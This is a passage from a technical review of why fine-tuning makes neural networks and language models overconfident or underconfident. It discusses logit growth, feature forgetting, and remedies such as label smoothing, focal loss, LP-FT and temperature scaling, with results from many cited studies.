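Carrell and colleagues deliberately left out pretraining, and Soudry and colleagues trained their network from scratch. Pretraining gives a model a better starting point, but Soudry and colleagues' theorem holds for any starting point, and fine-tuning usually minimises the same loss.

Pretraining rarely causes overconfidence, because a model that sees each example only once cannot fit it better than new data. Carrell and colleagues tested this by giving networks a million fresh images in every epoch, and test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that fine-tuning goes back to repeated passes over a small dataset.

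Theory specific to pretrained models is recent. *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) splits the growth of the gap between validation and training loss into a part from changes in the direction of the logits and a part from growth in their scale, which changes no predictions. In the worked example only the scale changes, and the gap at margin $m$ is exactly $0.1\,m$, or 0.2 at margin 2 and 0.6 at margin 6.

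Li and colleagues also explain why training accuracy keeps rising after validation accuracy has levelled off. Early updates use features that help many examples at once. After that, the loss can fall further only through features that each help a few training examples, and these transfer poorly to new data. They measured how differently the training examples' gradients are spread over the model's parameters. In all 90 fine-tuning runs, which covered three language models and six tasks, this measure was positively associated with the gap between training and validation accuracy. The association remained in 89 runs after they removed a linear time trend. Twenty runs with vision models gave the same result. They did not measure ECE, so this is evidence only that the conditions for overconfidence arise in pretrained models.

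*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B with LoRA on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. On ARC-Challenge, the hardest set, the model had a test error of 18.7% and an ECE of 0.172. It had an error of 7.2% and an ECE of 0.065 on ARC-Easy, and 6.6% and 0.064 on SciQ. Each ECE was more than 90% of the error rate, which is close to the maximum for an overconfident model with that accuracy. Only the LoRA matrices were trained, so a model can become this overconfident without updates to all its parameters.

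If logit growth is the cause, examples that a model already answers correctly should harm calibration most, because the model can lower its loss on them only by becoming more confident. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports this pattern in language models. Fine-tuning data that matched a model's prior knowledge made it overconfident, while data with new knowledge improved its calibration. A training method that treats the two kinds of data differently cut ECE by 57% on average in Llama3-8B.

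Logit growth doesn't explain every case. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked language models epoch by epoch, using the average log probability of their output as confidence. Fine-tuning tended to make BART, Llama-3.1 and several Gemma and Qwen models overconfident, but some combinations of model and data became underconfident. Logit growth also cannot account for the collapse in accuracy that Tanna and colleagues measured in some tabular models, because increasing the scale of the logits doesn't change a model's answers. The lost accuracy suggests that the logits changed direction, and one possible cause is that the models forgot pretrained features.

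### Calibration and refinement are best at different epochs

If training can improve a model's answers while making its confidence less accurate, the best epoch for one may not be the best for the other. Berta and colleagues plotted the two parts of the validation loss, calibration error and refinement error, for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration error reached its minimum before refinement error did, and the total loss was lowest at an epoch between the two.

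They explain the separation with a simple model, in which the cases in each of two equally common classes follow a bell-shaped distribution and a linear classifier with weights $w$ tells the classes apart. Let $w^*$ be the best possible weights and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the features, which sets the scale for measuring lengths. Two numbers describe the classifier:

$$\text{confidence level} = \|w\|_\Sigma, \qquad \text{expertise level } a_w = \frac{\langle w, w^* \rangle_\Sigma}{\|w\|_\Sigma}.$$

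The expertise level measures how well the direction of $w$ agrees with the best direction, and it alone determines the refinement error and the error rate. A classifier with 10% errors has an expertise level of about 2.56. It is calibrated if its confidence level is also 2.56, overconfident if higher, and underconfident if lower. Training does not force the two levels to be equal.

Berta and colleagues then varied a penalty on large weights, as a stand-in for training time. When most features were about equally informative, a case they associate with computer vision, calibration error reached its minimum before refinement error did in almost every setting. When a few informative features were hidden among many poor ones, refinement error reached its minimum first.

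Their remedy is to refine first and calibrate afterwards. After each epoch, the user fits a temperature on the validation data (temperature scaling) and records the remaining loss as an estimate of the refinement error. The user then keeps the model from the epoch with the lowest estimate and applies that epoch's temperature. For two network designs on three image datasets, this gave a lower test loss than choosing the epoch by ordinary validation loss and then applying temperature scaling.

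Neither these tests nor those on tabular data started from pretrained models, though Berta and colleagues suggest using the method for fine-tuning. They also found noisier results on small tabular datasets and warn that the method can overfit a small validation set, which is a serious limitation when labels are few.

*Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) shows that the epoch with the lowest test loss can be very different before and after corrections applied at the end of training. On a version of CIFAR-10 with label errors, raw test loss was lowest at about the 10th epoch, while corrected loss was lowest at the 30th. The 30th epoch had a higher raw loss (1.189 compared with 1.040) but a lower corrected loss (0.888 compared with 0.931). Berta and colleagues cite gains from choosing the epoch by corrected loss in the instruction tuning of language models, which suggests that this can work for pretrained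 models.

Soudry and colleagues instead advise choosing the stopping point by validation error and ignoring a rising validation loss. This makes sense for someone who needs only the model's answers. But validation error, like ROC AUC, does not change when the logits grow, so it cannot reveal overconfidence or underconfidence.

Underconfidence is a risk when fine-tuning adds a new output layer, which typically starts with small weights and gives every class a similar probability. Its weights can reach a good direction within a few steps, long before its logits have grown. Suppose the model in the worked example reaches its 90% accuracy when the margins are only 0.5. Its confidence is then 0.622 and its ECE is 0.278, nearly three times the ECE at margin 6. If later epochs don't improve validation accuracy, a rule that selects the earliest epoch with the best accuracy will keep this underconfident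 model. Such ties are common when the validation set is small.

The shortfall in confidence grows with the number of classes. With 50 classes, a model whose top logit is 2 above all the others has a confidence of only 0.131. If it is right 90% of the time, its ECE is 0.769, while an overconfident model with the same accuracy could have an ECE of at most 0.1.

### Four remedies as tests of the explanation

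If overconfidence comes from logits that keep growing after a model has fitted its training labels, methods that limit this growth should reduce ECE without lowering accuracy much. Xie and colleagues compared several such methods on Llama3-8B, again with LoRA.

| Method | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | ECE, SciQ | ECE, ARC-Challenge after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
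| Plain cross-entropy | 0.172 | 81.3% | 0.064 | 0.183 |
| Label smoothing | 0.152 | 79.8% | 0.032 | 0.187 |
| Focal loss | 0.130 | 80.9% | 0.045 | 0.163 |
| Mixup | 0.105 | 79.6% | 0.058 | 0.179 |
| Early model as anchor | 0.036 | 80.9% | 0.022 | 0.093 |

All four alternatives lowered ECE on new questions from the same dataset, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. These results fit the explanation, but the methods limit confidence in different ways, and their failures are also informative.

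**Label smoothing** lowers the training target for the true class from 1 to $1-\beta+\beta/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\beta$ is the smoothing rate, and raises the target for every other class from 0 to $\beta/K$. For two classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 19 \approx 2.9$. A larger margin raises the training loss, so the logits stop growing. But the stopping point depends on $\beta$, not on test accuracy. With a confidence of 0.95, a model that is right 90% of the time would still be overconfident by 0.05, and one that is right 99% of the time would be underconfident by 0.04.

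Label smoothing seems to impose a fixed ceiling of this kind on Llama3-8B. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its ECE. With label smoothing, this limit was 95.0% on ARC-Challenge and 96.0% on SciQ, compared with 98.6% and 99.8% for plain cross-entropy. A ceiling near 95% brings confidence close to accuracy on SciQ, where the model is right 93% of the time, but leaves a wide gap on ARC-Challenge. It also explains why label smoothing did not help on ARC-Challenge after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy. Average confidence was still at most 94.9%, while accuracy was 76.2%.

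Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested label smoothing in instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of instructions and good responses. They describe this training as updating all the parameters. With $\beta = 0.1$, ECE fell in all 27 combinations of three models, three training sets and three benchmarks, and accuracy changed by at most about one point. For Mistral-7B trained on the OpenHermes dataset, ECE on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell from 0.071 to 0.014. Two of the 27 pairs of results are identical for different models, probably because of a copying error.

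In the same study, label smoothing helped less as models got smaller, with a clear benefit for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model and much less for the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. The researchers attribute this to a limit on the size of the logits. The last layer computes the logits from a hidden vector, and a shorter vector allows only smaller logits. If the vocabulary is large, small logits cannot concentrate the probability on one word, so the model cannot become very confident and label smoothing has little to correct.

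Gemma2-2B fits this account less well. It is small and has a large vocabulary, but its ECE on MMLU was about 0.34 without smoothing and as low as 0.016 with it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a soft cap that Gemma2 places on its logits. That explanation is puzzling, since a cap should limit confidence.

**Focal loss** multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the true class:

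$$\text{focal loss} = -(1-p)^\gamma \log p.$$

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) shows that the focal loss gradient for the last layer equals the cross-entropy gradient times a factor that depends only on $p$, the probability of the true class, and $\gamma$, which sets how strongly the loss down-weights examples with high $p$. For $\gamma = 3$, the factor is 0.39 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.004 at $p = 0.9$, so training almost stops adjusting the model for examples that it already classifies correctly with high confidence. The loss is still lowest at $p = 1$, so focal loss slows the growth of the logits but does not limit their size.

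Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the mechanism with image networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the average test loss rose sharply after epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped. The increase came entirely from images that the network got wrong, as in the worked example. The last layer's weights became larger under cross-entropy than under focal loss at about when the networks started to become miscalibrated. For one network on CIFAR-100, replacing cross-entropy with focal loss ($\gamma = 3$) reduced ECE from 0.175 to 0.051, with slightly fewer errors.

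Focal loss can also slow the growth too much. For a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, ECE was 0.074 with cross-entropy and 0.161 with focal loss. The best correction after training with focal loss was to double the logits, which means that the network was underconfident.

Mixup trains on blends of two examples and blends their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 70% of one example and 30% of another is labeled 0.7 and 0.3, so a model cannot lower its loss by giving one class all the probability. Mixup had the lowest ECE of the three standard methods on ARC-Challenge but the highest on SciQ. Blended labels may not be the reason it helps. MIT, a variant designed to remove mixup's penalty on confidence, had an ECE of 0.065 on ARC-Challenge, versus 0.105 for mixup. Its accuracy matched plain cross-entropy's.

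**Early stopping** ends training before the logits have grown much. Xie and colleagues tracked validation ECE through training for a convolutional network, a vision transformer and Llama3-8B. In all three, ECE was lowest early on, and later epochs raised it while improving accuracy only slightly. We should expect such a minimum in a model that starts out underconfident, because its confidence must pass its accuracy as it rises. A low ECE then doesn't prove that the model can tell hard cases from easy ones.

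Stopping early lowers accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained a network with cross-entropy and kept the epoch with the best validation ECE, test ECE improved but test error was significantly higher.

Xie and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by saving a copy of the model at the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, then continuing to train with an added penalty. The penalty grows as the model's predictions move away from those of the saved copy and from class probabilities computed from the copy's internal features. Training can still correct answers, but the penalty discourages confidence on examples where the early copy was uncertain. On ARC-Challenge, this cut ECE from 0.172 to 0.036 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. When they fine-tuned on ARC-Easy and tested on ARC-Challenge, a setting where label smoothing had failed, the method halved ECE but lowered accuracy by 2.2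 points. The choice of copy mattered, since ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.097 when they used a later copy with higher validation accuracy and higher validation ECE.

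## Does losing pretrained features harm calibration?

Any network, pretrained or not, can become overconfident if its logits keep growing after it has fitted its labels. Full fine-tuning can also overwrite a pretrained model's general features, which describe many kinds of input. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. If the new features no longer separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, the model will be about as confident on both.

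Keeping a model close to its pretrained state usually improves its calibration, especially on data unlike the fine-tuning data. The evidence that losing pretrained features causes miscalibration is weaker. Methods that keep the model close to its pretrained state also limit logit growth, which could also explain the improvement, and several studies find that the features largely survive fine-tuning but the model's outputs no longer reflect them.

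### How forgetting could raise confidence

The output layer computes the logits only from the hidden vector that the layers below produce. Suppose this vector is a single number, there are two classes, and the output layer multiplies the number by 6 to get the margin. Familiar inputs lie near +1 or −1, so the model's confidence on them is about 0.998. The pretrained layers place an unrelated passage of text at 0.1, which gives a margin of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.65. If fine-tuning changes those layers and they place the passage at 0.9, the margin becomes 5.4 and the confidence 0.996.

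Temperature scaling cannot undo this. Dividing the logits by 3 lowers confidence to 0.88 on the familiar inputs and 0.86 on the passage, which are still almost equal. Temperature scaling should work well on overconfidence caused only by logit growth, at least on familiar data. Overconfidence from forgetting should be worst on unfamiliar data and hard to correct.

### The main test

The study by He and colleagues is still the most direct test of this explanation, although its model, RoBERTa-base, dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on three tasks and tested each classifier on new examples from the same dataset and on a shifted dataset for the same task. They averaged over five runs and computed ECE with 10 bins.

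The clearest failure was in paraphrase detection. The model was trained on pairs of Quora questions to judge whether they mean the same thing. On new Quora pairs, its accuracy was 91.3% and its ECE was 0.024. On pairs of sentences from Twitter, accuracy fell to 86.2% and ECE rose to 0.101.

He and colleagues also gave this model Wikipedia text, which has no correct label in the task. Its average confidence on that text was higher than on either paraphrase dataset throughout training and approached 100% after three epochs. In two-dimensional plots of the hidden vectors, text from different sources was separated in the pretrained model but mixed together in the fine-tuned one. This matches the example above, but such plots distort distances, and ECE requires correct labels, which the Wikipedia text lacks.

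### Three ways to stay near the starting point

If forgetting pretrained features harms calibration, methods that prevent forgetting should lower ECE. He et al. tested several such methods that other researchers had designed for accuracy or efficiency, and one of their own.

**Decay towards pretrained weights** adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2,$$

where $w$ are the current parameters and $w_0$ the pretrained ones. Ordinary weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, and this version pulls them back to where they started. With $\lambda = 10$, the value used for one of the tasks, a parameter that has moved by 0.01 feels a pull of 0.1. It moves further only if the gradient from the task is stronger than that.

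At each training step, **Mixout** replaces each parameter with its pretrained value with some probability. This probability was 0.9 in all three tasks, so the model had to perform well while most of its parameters were the original ones.

**Joint training on masked words** constrains what the model computes and leaves the parameters free to move. RoBERTa's pretraining consisted of guessing hidden words in text, and He and colleagues kept this exercise going during fine-tuning:

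$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{masked words}}.$$

One version used the task's own text. Another used Wikipedia text from the pretraining corpus and trained the model to reproduce the pretrained model's probabilities for each hidden word.

| ECE | SNLI | MNLI (shifted) | Quora | Twitter (shifted) | SWAG | HellaSWAG (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
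| Decay towards pretrained weights | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.082 |
| Mixout | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Masked words, task text | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.065 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia text | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.052 |

The task in SNLI and MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in SWAG and HellaSWAG it is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. ECE was lower than after full fine-tuning in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Some of the reductions were large, such as the fall from 0.101 to 0.013 on Twitter, where accuracy was also slightly higher (86.5%).

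The smallest values are too close together to rank the methods. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.007 to 0.010 by chance on the SNLI and MNLI test sets, which have about 5,000 examples each. All four methods are close to that level on MNLI.

The two methods that constrain the parameters sometimes reduced accuracy. Mixout lowered it by 2.5 points on Twitter, and its results there varied widely between runs. Joint training lowered accuracy by less than one point on every test set, but it took one and a half to two times as long as full fine-tuning.

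He and colleagues also tried LoRA and adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen network. Both methods lowered ECE on the first four test sets but raised it on SWAG, where LoRA increased it from 0.014 to 0.051. LoRA also lowered accuracy on five of the six test sets, by up to four points.

### Why the test does not settle the cause

He et al. measured the pretrained model's calibration on guessing hidden words rather than on classification, and it was uneven even on that task. With 15% of the words hidden, ECE was 0.039 on Wikipedia text and between 0.027 and 0.075 on the six task datasets. On SWAG's text it was 0.057, four times the fine-tuned classifier's ECE on SWAG. The pretrained model did worst on Twitter text, so part of the classifier's poor calibration there may come from the text itself. ECE for guessing words and ECE for classification aren't directly comparable,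 but these results give little support to the idea that fine-tuning destroyed calibration the model already had.

The remedies also do more than preserve features. Pulling parameters back towards their starting values limits how far training can raise the logits, so a lower ECE could come from either preserved features or this limit. The joint-training method includes a separate penalty on the length of the hidden vector, and He and colleagues observe that its effect resembles temperature scaling. Training on Wikipedia text also exposes the model to more varied writing, which may improve calibration whether or not it preserves pretrained features.

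He et al. also chose the settings for joint training partly on validation data from the shifted datasets, but ran full fine-tuning with default settings at a single learning rate. The comparison therefore probably overstates the advantage of joint training under shift.

As they increased $\alpha$, the hidden vectors stayed closer to those of the pretrained model and ECE fell step by step, which supports their explanation more specifically. Another result counts against it, because preserved features did not by themselves lower confidence. After joint training on task text, the hidden vectors clearly separated Wikipedia passages from the task's own text, yet the model remained highly confident on the Wikipedia passages.

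The fine-tuning sets were also large, from about 74,000 examples for SWAG to 549,000 for SNLI. The results are therefore little evidence about projects with a few hundred labels, where logits should grow much more.

### Linear probing before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning for classification usually starts with a new, randomly initialized output layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained how this can damage the layers below. While the output layer is still wrong, its errors also change the features, but only along the directions in which the training inputs vary.

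A model with two inputs shows the effect. Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the model is

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2).$$

Pretraining has found good features, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and only the output weight $v$ remains to be learned. In every fine-tuning example, $x_2$ is zero. Linear probing keeps the features fixed and learns $v = 2$, which is right for all inputs.

Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2. With small steps, it ends at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. The gradient for $b_2$ is always zero, so $b_2$ stays at 1. The model then computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is correct on the training data, but its coefficient on $x_2$ is more than a third too low. If $v$ starts at 2, the training error is already zero and the features don't change.

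This suggests fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model from there (LP-FT). Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten image benchmarks with shifted test sets. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on data like the training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% against 66%). LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point on data like the training data and 10 points on shifted data, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing under shift when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

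These results all concern accuracy. Tests of calibration are much less favourable to LP-FT. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, measured a version of ECE that takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Calibration error | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
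| CIFAR-10 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10, shifted | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.114 |
| DomainNet | 0.036 | 0.163 | 0.043 |
| DomainNet, shifted | 0.074 | 0.362 | 0.110 |
| Living17 | 0.069 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Living17, shifted | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.126 |

LP-FT was better calibrated than full fine-tuning on DomainNet, which consists of drawings, paintings and photographs of the same objects. Full fine-tuning was also less accurate there, scoring 76% on the original data against 90% for LP-FT. On CIFAR-10, LP-FT was worse calibrated than full fine-tuning on both test sets.

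Living17, a set of animal photographs, is the most informative case. Trivedi and colleagues scored how similar each adapted model's features were to the pretrained ones, where 1 means identical. LP-FT left the features almost unchanged, scoring 0.99 against 0.78 for full fine-tuning, but it had the higher calibration error under shift, 0.126 against 0.071. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the adapted models rely on simple cues that fail on shifted data. Modified versions of LP-FT designed to reduce this reliance helped to some extent.

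Results for CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, depend on its size and design. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim et al., 2023) reports ECE averaged over five shifted datasets for three versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. For the mid-sized transformer, ViT-B/16, ECE was 0.219 after full fine-tuning and 0.147 after LP-FT. ECE was higher after LP-FT than after full fine-tuning for the other two models, at 0.252 versus 0.204 for the larger transformer, ViT-L/14, and 0.327 versus 0.280 for a convolutional network. LP-FT also failed to improve accuracy under shift in those two models, so the procedure may not have worked there.

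In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) suggest why LP-FT can harm calibration even when it protects features. Linear probing can lower the loss only by changing the output layer, so the output weights grow. On RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs, their overall size in RoBERTa-base rose from 0.78 to 31, while ordinary full fine-tuning left it at 0.78.

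Large output weights protect the pretrained features, because a small change in the hidden vector produces a large change in the logits. These weights also carry over into the final model and make it more confident. ECE on RTE was 0.217 after LP-FT and 0.212 after full fine-tuning. Temperature scaling reduced both to about 0.05, which suggests that most of the miscalibration in both models came from logit scale. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in CLIP, where LP-FT raised calibration error slightly and temperature scaling removed the increase.

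### Do the features survive fine-tuning?

*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) examined what full fine-tuning damages by training image classifiers on only half of the classes they could already recognize. On two sets of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, average accuracy on the trained half rose from 23.5% to 81.3%. Accuracy on the absent half fell from 23.8% to 3.5%, which looks like severe forgetting.

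They then ignored the output layer and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. By this measure, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%, so the features had improved even for classes missing from the fine-tuning data. The model could also still tell the absent classes apart when it had to choose only among them.

The damage was in the logits, where fine-tuning had raised the scores of the trained classes relative to the absent ones, so the model assigned nearly every image to a trained class. Adding one constant to the logits of all absent classes restored most of the lost ability. With a constant estimated from the fine-tuning data alone, accuracy was 54.0% on the absent classes and 60.1% on the trained ones.

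Mai and colleagues use "calibration" to mean this correction, which makes two groups of logits comparable, and they judge it by accuracy. They did not measure whether confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. Their results are still relevant to that question, because on images from the absent classes, the total probability the model gave to those classes fell as training went on. This is a serious error in the model's probabilities, and it arose without any loss of features.

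Plain stochastic gradient descent preserved the absent classes at every learning rate tested, but Adam and similar algorithms, which are used to fine-tune most language models, did so only at small learning rates. The benefit also shrank when the trained classes were few or very different from the absent ones, for example when the model trained only on dogs.

Language models show a similar split between features and outputs. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented answers to unanswerable questions more often after they fine-tuned it on a question-answering dataset. Yet linear classifiers trained on the original model's hidden vectors to separate answerable from unanswerable questions still worked well on the fine-tuned model, after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Sixty further training steps on examples of admitting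 ignorance restored much of the lost behaviour.

Shi and colleagues also reset selected neurons to their pretrained values, with a small correction to keep the rest of the network working. The model's F1 score for recognising questions about things that don't exist rose from 35 to 72, and its accuracy on the fine-tuning task barely changed (30.7% to 30.3%). Fine-tuning had therefore overwritten useful pretrained values, but it affected how the model expressed uncertainty more than the information behind it. The study measured refusals, and a model that refuses at the right times can still give badly calibrated probabilities.

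Whether pretrained features survive may depend on how long fine-tuning lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol can be written in several equivalent forms, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms, and their loss on text containing those forms rose. But the models' hidden vectors still represented the missing and retained forms as equivalent, and began to separate them only after orders of magnitude more steps.

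The slow loss of features came from random drift in the parameters. The number of steps before the outputs changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the number before the features changed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Regularizing towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented this loss, while ordinary weight decay made it happen sooner.

Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. They did not measure calibration, and we cannot judge from their timescales whether a typical fine-tuning run is short or long. For example, the fine-tuning on question pairs by He and colleagues lasted about 34,000 steps, at a tenth of the learning rate that Luo and colleagues mainly used.

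Features can still lose information about uncertainty. Xie and colleagues classified images without the output layer, using how close each image's features were to the average features of each class. For a convolutional network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the ECE of these predictions was lowest at epoch 60 and rose afterwards. Images that had been near the boundary between classes moved into the tight clusters around each class, so their features no longer marked them as hard cases. In a model like this, replacing or rescaling the output layer could not recover all of that information. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, however, replacing the output layer of a fine-tuned network with TabPFN substantially reduced calibration error, so the fine-tuned features were still good enough to support better probabilities.

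### Does less forgetting bring better calibration?

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) introduces FINCH, which reduces forgetting in language models by adjusting the learning rate according to the loss. The researchers asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score of the stated confidence by 14.7 points, while FINCH raised it by 9.1, so reducing forgetting removed a little over a third of the harm. Some of that harm may be lost knowledge rather than miscalibration, because the Brier score also reflects refinement.

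A model can keep its skills and still be poorly calibrated. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) examines self-distillation fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own outputs. Earlier work had found that this method prevents models from forgetting skills. A model trained this way on tool use and then on chemistry questions had an ECE of 0.513 on chemistry. A variant that also trains the model's confidence reached the same accuracy with an ECE of 0.126. Chemistry was the last task the model learned, so the high ECE reflects the effect of training in sequence more than forgetting an old task.

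Confidence estimates on older tasks can become unreliable before accuracy drops. *Continual Calibration* (2026) studies language models fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks. The models give a set of possible answers, using a probability threshold chosen so that the set contains the right answer at a fixed rate, such as 90%. After further fine-tuning, that rate can drop sharply on an old task while accuracy still looks good. A team that checks only accuracy after each update would miss the change, and any system that uses the model's confidence to decide when to consult a person would be using outdated thresholds.

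## Do language models lose calibration when fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning makes many language models overconfident in the probabilities they assign to their answers, especially when the training data repeat what the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning can greatly improve calibration on tasks the pretrained model does badly. There is less evidence on other forms of confidence, such as percentages the model writes out.

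### Early work on text classifiers

The first studies fine-tuned BERT (2018) and its successor RoBERTa to classify text. They reached opposite conclusions, largely because they compared the models with different baselines. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found both models well calibrated on data like the training data. On shifted data, the models' calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of baseline models. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reported severe miscalibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.5% for fine-tuned BERT and 4.0% for a convolutional network. But the convolutional network had a different architecture and was not a pretrained language model, so the comparison does not show how fine-tuning affected BERT's calibration.

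Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) varied the training in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* and found that confidence kept rising as training went on, for both right and wrong answers. Confidence also rose with the number of training examples, which is less worrying because accuracy usually rises with more data too. Logit growth would explain the rising confidence in wrong answers.

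Classifiers like these usually give no probabilities for their task before fine-tuning, a problem that He and colleagues also faced. Generative models, which write their answers as text, mostly avoid it, because a researcher can give Llama, for example, the same multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning. However, a generative model's confidence can mean several things.

### Three kinds of confidence

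A language model writes text in small units called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If the answer is a single token, its probability can serve as the model's confidence in that answer. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had models answer with a 1 or a 0 and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. If a model gives 0.60 to "1", 0.20 to "0" and the rest to other tokens, its confidence in "1" is 0.75.

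Calibration is harder to measure for longer answers. A common confidence score is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, which depends on how predictable the wording is as well as how sure the model is of the content. For example, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It is Paris" a probability of 0.4. Its total probability for Paris is then 0.9, but each wording on its own gets 0.5 or less. Researchers call this surface form competition.

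Another approach is to generate several answers and compare them. If nine out of ten samples agree, the model's confidence is probably fairly high. Some methods vary the answers with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. Others use beam search to keep the few most probable candidate answers, then compare their probabilities. Many of these scores are not probabilities. For instance, a variance of 0.7 in text similarity across samples does not mean a 70% chance of being right, so ECE cannot be computed from it directly.

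The third approach is to prompt the model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, which it generates as ordinary text.

Fine-tuning may affect token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement under dropout differently. The cross-entropy loss acts directly on token probabilities, and logit growth raises the probability of the model's chosen answer. The loss affects stated confidence only indirectly, unless the training data contain such statements. A model's probability for its chosen answer could rise from 0.70 to 0.95 while it still writes "80" when asked how confident it is. Agreement under dropout depends on how robust an answer is to randomly dropping units, which training could increase or decrease. A finding about one kind of confidence is therefore weak evidence about another.

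### Token probabilities and what the model already knows

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* reports the clearest experiment on what causes overconfidence in token probabilities. The researchers asked Llama3-8B each training question several times and sorted the questions into known and unknown by whether it answered correctly. They then used OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, to build six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known questions.

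Calibration got worse as the share of known questions grew, on OpenBookQA and two other datasets. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to worsen it. Accuracy did not follow a similarly regular trend.

The training curves show how this happened. During training on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas the two rose together during training on unknown questions. Training on known questions also made confidence less useful for spotting errors, because the model's average confidence ended above 85% on both right and wrong answers. At step 600, a random right answer had a 0.77 chance of having higher confidence than a random wrong one after training on known questions, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown ones.

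These curves fit the logit growth account, but the experiment's design allows another explanation. Unknown questions are by definition ones the model tends to get wrong, so training only on them repeatedly penalises its usual answers. That would hold its confidence down whether or not it gained any knowledge. Unknown questions are also probably harder, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of novelty.

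Simply deleting known questions does not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, although accuracy improved. Fine-tuning on new facts can also lead models to invent answers, according to earlier work cited in the paper.

Their method, CogCalib, keeps all the data and treats the two kinds differently:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + I \cdot \alpha\, L_{\text{cal}}.$$

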